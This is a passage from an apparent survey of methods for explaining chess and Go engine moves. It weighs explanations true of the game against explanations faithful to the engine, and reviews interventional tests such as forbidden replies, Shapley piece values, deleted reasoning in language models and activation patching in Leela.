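The Go experiments include a famous move by the program AlphaGo, which played at P10 on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Press and Golubev compared P10 with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives and found three motifs that hold after P10 but not after the others.

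The motifs came from a language model, the scores from KataGo, and the positions used for discovery from a database of games by strong players, so AlphaGo had no part in this explanation. If the motifs are right, a Go player can learn something true from them about why P10 was good. But as Press and Golubev acknowledge, their score does not measure whether the ideas reproduce an engine's reasoning. People who write and study explanations disagree about whether it is enough for an explanation to be true of the game.

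### The case for reasons true of the game

A student who asks why c4 is better than d4 wants to learn to find similar moves alone. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning a better internal model for future decisions as one purpose of human explanations. A person can't improve their model of chess with a neural network's millions of evaluations, but can with an idea that holds in new positions, whichever program chose the move. Chess trainers have always explained moves by players like Kasparov without a record of their thoughts, and students judge the lesson by whether the idea works on the board.

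Describing the engine's computation faithfully can make a lesson worse. Two engines may choose the same move through different computations, and a student gains nothing from learning both. If the engine chose the right move but its search missed a mate, a teacher should describe the mate.

Crafty has no term for a bad bishop, so a commentator who mentions one tells the student more than Crafty's terms do. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the same kind of gap outside games. It took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model to predict the response. It then ranked the genes in two ways. One ranking credited only genes that the model used. The other shared credit among genes whose levels rise and fall together, even if the model ignored some of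 them, and it found more of the 40. A sparse model may pick one gene from a related group and leave out the one that matters, and a ranking that credits only the genes the model uses will miss that gene too.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly reliable model does not establish how the world works. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests the mechanism behind the outcomes. For example, a network might rate a kind of position highly because a white knight stands on f5, when White is winning because Black's king is exposed and the knight merely tends to be there too. Commentary that cites the knight would be faithful to the network but would mislead readers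 about why White is winning. A claim about chess therefore has to be tested on chess positions, as Press and Golubev's method does with its motifs.

### The case for the engine's own reasons

The sentence "Stockfish prefers c4 because it restricts Black's pieces" is a claim about Stockfish. It is false if Stockfish would have preferred c4 just as strongly without the restriction, even if masters approve of the explanation and it helps students improve.

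The difference matters to anyone working with the engine itself. Chen, Janizek and colleagues' other example is a bank that uses a model to refuse loans. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know which features this model responds to. The researchers trained a model on real loan records and reset each applicant's features to the average, in the order that each ranking gave. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the ranking that credited only features the model used. The other ranking sometimes included features that the model ignored, and changing those had no effect on the predicted risk. An engine developer who wants to fix a misjudgement is in the applicant's position. If the commentary attributes the misjudgement to king safety but the network's error comes from something else, retraining on king safety will not help.

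Explanations that are true only of the game, and not of the engine, are also likely to fail where people need them most. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an explanation method must work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and that judging it by what the model should have done pushes the evaluation back towards plausibility. A commentator who looks for good chess reasons will find one for almost any good move, including a lucky one, so the engine will seem to understand positions that it does not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on accidental correlations. A player who has read a hundred sound explanations will expect sound reasons behind the next move too, and will have no warning when the engine reaches a position where the patterns it relies on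 lead to a bad move.

A strong engine's reasons for a move may also not resemble a player's. In the transformer study described earlier, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probes detected human concepts with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of move. Unless the probes missed concepts that were present, commentary about outposts and central control doesn't describe anything the network computes in those layers.

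### Which claim the sentence makes

Part of the dispute disappears once it is clear what an explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine what it claims, and that its purpose and use have to settle this. "c4 is better because it restricts Black's pieces" needs only to be true of chess, while "Stockfish chose c4 because it restricts Black's pieces" needs evidence from Stockfish. Spinnato's method in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* can provide such evidence by removing pieces from the board and recording how the engine's score changes. Press and Golubev say they want to explain why an engine prefers a move, but they test whether the explanation is true of chess.

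The first form is enough for teaching, and a commentary program loses nothing by using it. However, BinProp's evidence for it is weaker than teaching requires, because a motif can accompany an advantage without causing it. Oh and Jin raise the same objection about networks. The nearby negatives reduce this risk but don't remove it. Nobody has yet tested whether students play better after reading BinProp's explanations, though Das and Chernova's study of endgame practice shows how such a test could be run.

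BinProp's score tests whether a motif fits Stockfish's evaluations, which doesn't guarantee that the motif is a true reason a position is good. If Stockfish consistently overrated some type of position, BinProp would search for motifs that fit the error and count them as successes. This risk is real in Go, where researchers have built programs that beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. Stockfish is strong enough that its evaluations can safely be assumed correct for most positions, and a motif that fits correct evaluations also fits the game. But a motif can fit the evaluations without being a true reason when Stockfish is wrong or is right by luck. The test can't reveal either case, because it treats Stockfish's preferred move as best and its scores as correct.

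## Testing a rationale by changing the position, the search or the network

A motif can be present after every good move and still not be why the engine prefers a particular one. A researcher can test whether a stated reason matters by removing it and checking whether the engine still chooses the same move.

### Forbidding a reply

In the invented tree, White plays A because Black can answer B with r. A direct test of this rationale is to forbid r after B and search again:

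| Search | Value of A | Value of B | White plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.9 | +0.2 | A |
| Without r after B | +0.9 | +1.0 | B |

The choice changes, so the rationale "A prevents r" passes.

This test is easy to run on a chess engine, because a user can restrict the search to a list of moves in the current position. A program would set up the position after B and list every black reply except r. It would also have to clear the scores saved from the first search, since some may depend on r. Black may also make a waiting move and carry out the same threat a turn later, in which case B's value hardly rises and a sound rationale fails the test.

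The length of the search determines which claim the test checks. If the original search never reached r, repeating it without r changes nothing, so the claim "the engine rejected B because of r" fails. A long search from the position after B would find r, and forbidding r would then raise B's value, so the claim "B is bad because of r" passes. Lu and colleagues also search again from a chosen point in the tree, but they only add simulations and never forbid a move, so their method can't show that a choice depended on a particular move.

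### Removing an evaluation term

A rival rationale might be that A makes White's king safer. If the engine has a hand-written evaluation, a programmer can test this by setting the weight of king safety to zero and searching again. In the four-term version of the invented tree, A's line ends at 90 centipawns, including 45 for king safety. The line after B and r ends at 20, including 60 for king safety and −100 for the lost pawn.

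| Evaluation | Value of A | Value of B | White plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 90 | 20 | A |
| Without king safety | 45 | −40 | A |
| Without material | 90 | 100 | B |

The second row assumes that Black's best replies stay the same. White still prefers A, by 85 centipawns instead of 70, so the king-safety rationale fails. Without the material term, r would leave White with 120, so Black would choose one of the other replies, which leave White with 100, and White would play B. The rationale "B loses a pawn" therefore passes.

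A neural engine has no king-safety weight to set to zero. A researcher can change the board instead, but this changes other things too. Suppose the black knight that plays r also attacks the squares around White's king. Deleting the knight makes the king safer but also removes r. The engine then switches to B, and the king-safety rationale appears to pass the test even though r was the reason for the choice. One precaution is to make the king safer in several ways, such as by moving a pawn in front of it or deleting a different attacker. If the engine still prefers A after most of these changes, king safety probably wasn't the reason.

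### When either of two causes is enough

A true rationale can also fail this test. Suppose Black has another strong reply to B, called s, which leaves White with +0.3. Forbidding r raises B's value only from +0.2 to +0.3, so White still plays A. Forbidding only s leaves B at +0.2. White switches to B only if both replies are forbidden.

Suppose replies r and s each refute move B. An alpha-beta search that tries r first would abandon B without examining s. The sentence "the engine rejected B because of r" would then be faithful to the search, but it would fail a test that forbids r, because s still refutes B. A more careful test would also forbid pairs and larger groups of replies, though the number of groups grows quickly. For a student, the better explanation is that B allows both r and s.

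### Removing pieces from the board

*PAWN* (2026) applies the simplest version of this idea to single pieces. It defines the value of piece *x* in position *P* as the engine's evaluation with the piece minus the evaluation without it:

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

It excludes kings and skips any removal that would make the position illegal.

This definition has a problem when either of two causes is sufficient on its own. Suppose White's winning chance is 50% if at least one of two black defenders is on the board, and 100% if neither is. Removing just one defender changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero, even though Black loses if both are removed.

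Spinnato deals with such cases by using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The program considers boards with many different subsets of the pieces and calculates what each piece adds on average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of pieces other than the kings, and *f(S)* is White's winning chance when only the kings and the pieces in *S* are on the board. If the pieces are added one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* come before piece *i*. In the example, the defender added first lowers White's chance by 0.5, and the other changes nothing further. Each defender comes first in half the orders, so each gets a value of −0.25.

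In one position that Spinnato analysed with Stockfish 17.1, White's active rook counts for 0.56 and Black's trapped rook for 0.32. In another, White's pawn on f4 counts against White, because without it White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions. The method also reveals differences between engines. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish's evaluation depends much more on White's rook on f6 than on Black's queen, while Leela's depends on both about equally.

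The calculation takes a lot of computing. With 14 pieces there are 16,384 subsets, and with the 30 non-king pieces of a full board there are over a billion. Spinnato samples at most 10,000 and gives about 14 pieces as a practical limit. If the engine rejects an altered position, the program switches the side to move, and if that also fails, it records a draw. Spinnato warns that the results are averages over many boards, so a player can't use them to predict what would happen if one piece were removed from the actual position.

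These values also explain a position's score rather than the choice of move. A piece can contribute a lot to White's winning chances but contribute equally after moves A and B. To explain the choice, a program would have to calculate the values after each move and subtract one set from the other.

Puri and colleagues, whose highlighted pieces helped players solve puzzles, measure the effect on the choice itself. They turn the engine's values *Q* for the available moves into shares that add up to 1:

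$$P(A) = \frac{e^{Q(A)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(a)}}$$

They then calculate Δ*p*, the amount by which this share falls when a piece is removed. In the invented tree, A's share is 0.67. Suppose r is a knight move, and deleting the knight both rules out r and adds 3 pawns to the value of each of White's moves. A is then worth 3.9 and B 4.0, so A's share falls to 0.48. Deleting White's queen would lower both values by about 9 pawns and leave A's share at 0.67. The measure therefore isn't affected by changes that shift every move's value equally, which removes one side effect of editing the board.

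Puri and colleagues combine Δ*p* with another factor:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

*D* measures how much removing the piece changes the other moves' values relative to one another, and the larger the change, the less relevant the piece counts as being. In one of their examples, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6. Deleting a black pawn on c6 improves a different bishop move, to b4, but doesn't change the value of the chosen move, so they consider the pawn irrelevant. This makes sense for explaining why the move to b6 works. But if a student asks why White didn't move the bishop to b4, the pawn may be the answer. The formula therefore penalises reasons like r, which favour the chosen move by making an alternative worse.

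To check the highlights, three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. The program's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces at 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the highlights are plausible, but the evidence that they are faithful comes from removing pieces. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing one piece at a time misses pairs of pieces that can replace each other, and that no removal can show that an empty square mattered.

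### Deleting parts of a written search

Before choosing a move, language models often write out a search of candidate moves, replies and continuations. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this written search determines the move. They used a version of four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, where players can place a piece on any empty square. They avoided chess and Go because language models may have memorized too much about them.

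Chen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to convert 9,696 reasoning texts from 14 models into search trees. They then compared several formulas for predicting each move from its tree. One used minimax over the whole tree. Another, which they call myopic, evaluated only the positions directly after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted the moves better for every model they analysed. Where the two formulas disagreed and one of them was right, the myopic formula was right in 1,236 cases and minimax in 512.

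A good fit doesn't prove that the models ignore the deeper lines, so the researchers also deleted paragraphs and had three of the models finish their answers again. These are the shares of turns in which the move changed:

| Text that the researchers deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Conclusion and all analysis of the main rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
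| Conclusion and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Conclusion and only the deeper analysis of the main rejected move | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The written analysis clearly affects the choice, but the deeper lines have little effect. The last row is the closest match to the invented tree. One of these models might consider A and B, write that B allows r, and choose A. Deleting only the passage about r from its analysis of B would seldom change its move. The explanation "I rejected B because of r" would therefore usually be unfaithful, even if r does refute B.

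This conclusion may not hold, for two reasons. A paragraph about B may already contain a verdict that the model reached by considering r, and that verdict would remain after the deletion. The myopic formula also counts visible threats, such as three opposing pieces in a row, so it can penalize B for a threatened reply without looking a move ahead. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games.

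### Changing activations inside Leela

Forbidding r in a search doesn't remove what the engine's network may have recognized about r without searching. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether Leela's policy network takes future moves into account. They used activation patching, as follows:

1. Take a puzzle that the network solves but a weaker version does not.
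2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affects the network's preferred move but has little effect on the weaker version.
3. Run the network on both boards.
4. Copy the activations for one square in one layer from the changed board into the run on the original board.
5. Measure how much less probable the correct move becomes.

McGrath and colleagues had warned that altered activations may not correspond to any real position, but the activations copied here at least come from an actual board. Leela's network normally also receives earlier positions from the game. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current one, so a researcher has to change only one board, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains.

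In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 with the third move. The activations for h4 were especially important in the middle layers, although nothing moves there until White's next turn. Across 22,500 puzzles, patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55, which would reduce it to 37%.

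Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting the single number for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. So the sentence "Leela plays the knight move because the rook can then give mate" can be faithful even without any search.

Their experiment is less informative about r, the opponent's reply to a move that White rejects. Jenner and colleagues followed the correct line instead, and found that the squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important. They don't know why, but suggest that the reply was usually obvious, or that hiding it from the network doesn't make the first move look worse. Their puzzles are also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, mostly to capture a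 sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) come closer to testing a reason a commentator might give. They read off the move Leela's network would choose after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The right move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced it with a quiet move. Patching showed that the network still represented the winning continuation. The researchers suspected that its later layers favoured safe moves, so they changed the activations to reduce this preference. The network then found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

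This supports the rationale "the network avoided the sacrifice because it preferred safety" for many of these positions, but does not establish it for each one, because a strong enough push towards aggression could produce a sacrifice regardless of why the network had avoided it. The result also comes from the policy network without search. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the one it chose, so a search would often correct the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues' safety rationale could then explain the network's first preference but not the move the engine plays.

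### Commentary trained to encode KataGo's win rate

Ananthula and Kumarappan tried to build a connection between commentary and an engine's evaluation during training. Each of their examples contains a Go position, a comment on it and one of ten ranges for KataGo's win rate. A small language model reads the example, and a simple classifier tries to predict the range from the average of the model's activations over the words of the comment. Training minimizes

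$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{claim}} L_{\text{claim}} + \lambda_{\text{cons}} L_{\text{cons}}$$

The three terms measure the error in next-word prediction, in the stated win rate and in the classifier's range. The last term rewards the model for encoding KataGo's win rate in its activations for the comment.

The researchers used 3,373 positions for training and 375 for testing. In the swap test, they replaced the comment with one from a different position and checked which position's range the classifier predicted:

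| What the model learned to predict | Correct range | Range of the swapped comment | Range of the original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.6% | 10% | 11% |
| Text and win rate | 25.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Text and range | 78.7% | 52% | 14% |
| Text, win rate and range | 81.1% | 55% | 14% |
| Text, win rate and shuffled ranges | 16.0% | 17% | 10% |

The model in the second row predicted KataGo's win rate almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. A model can therefore predict the win rate accurately whether or not it uses the comment, which is the problem the extra training was meant to solve.

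The gap between 81.1% and 25.1% is hard to interpret, however. According to the description of the experiment, the classifier was untrained in the first two rows. The two most extreme ranges contain about 56% of the positions, so always guessing the more common one would be right at least 28% of the time. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the activations of the finished model from the second row.

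The appendix describes the comments as reviews by human experts in one place, but in another as generated from templates for this experiment, partly using KataGo's win probability. If templates generated the comments, they already contain information about the answer, so it is no surprise that the classifier can recover it or that its predictions follow a swapped comment. The test also shows only what can be read from the activations for a comment, not whether the model writes accurate commentary.

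In other experiments in the appendix, the part of the model that makes claims about the position can use only the activations for the explanation, with no direct access to the board. With a larger model, 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, this part predicted the right win-rate range 31.5% of the time, little better than always guessing a common range. It did best at predicting how contested the whole board was, with 86.5% accuracy. The results include no matching run without the restriction, so its effect is unknown. Even with the restriction, the activations can carry information about the board that the explanation's words don't express, so a claim can depend on them without depending on anything a reader sees.

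An experiment with computer code shows that a model's activations can encode the right facts about a program while its explanation is wrong. The classifier recovered properties of a program, such as its running time, from the activations for the explanation with 98.6% accuracy. In a follow-up run, the model also stated these properties correctly in separate labels, yet its prose described the wrong program, such as saying that a sorting program adds up a list. Increasing the weight of the classifier's error 10,000-fold didn't help, because that error trains the activations, and only the text error directly trains the wording.

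The model wrote mismatched explanations partly because Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained it on code paired with explanations of different code. The experiment shows that activations can encode the right answer while the text is wrong, but not that this would happen often in a model trained on matching explanations. It still gives a reason not to use a concept probe as evidence that commentary is faithful.

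The researchers ran their strongest test on artificial data. They replaced the activations for the explanation with those from another example. With the extra training, the model's claim followed the replacement in 73 to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without it. They leave trying this in Go for later work. They also propose rewarding generated text directly. In a first trial, they scored answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on the recommended move, the continuation, the win rate and the score lead, with format counting for 5%. As with LoGos, the reward does not depend on whether the reasons are true.

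### Which tests researchers have run on commentary

None of these studies removed a cause named in generated commentary and checked whether the engine still chose the same move:

| Intervention | What researchers applied it to | Text involved |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a reply and search again | no published test among these studies | none |
| Remove pieces | evaluations and moves by Stockfish, Leela and the Go engine MiniGo | none, only highlights and numbers |
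| Delete reasoning | language models playing four-in-a-row | the models' reasoning about their own moves |
| Patch or steer activations | Leela's policy network | none |
| Swap comments | a small model trained on KataGo's win rates | comments supplied with the positions |

Some published commentary is specific enough to test now. In one example, QUEEN explains that a pawn advance to e4 is worse than its recommended queen move because Black can exchange pawns and then move a knight to g4. A program could test whether this reason is correct by forbidding the knight move after the exchange and using a Stockfish search to check whether the advance becomes as good as the queen move. Because QUEEN chooses its move without a search, testing whether it chose the move for that reason would require changing its activations.

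Vaguer commentary is harder to test in this way. LoGos's phrase "establishing strong positional influence" doesn't name a reply, a piece or a feature to remove. Someone would have to decide what change to the board would make such a claim false before a program could test it.
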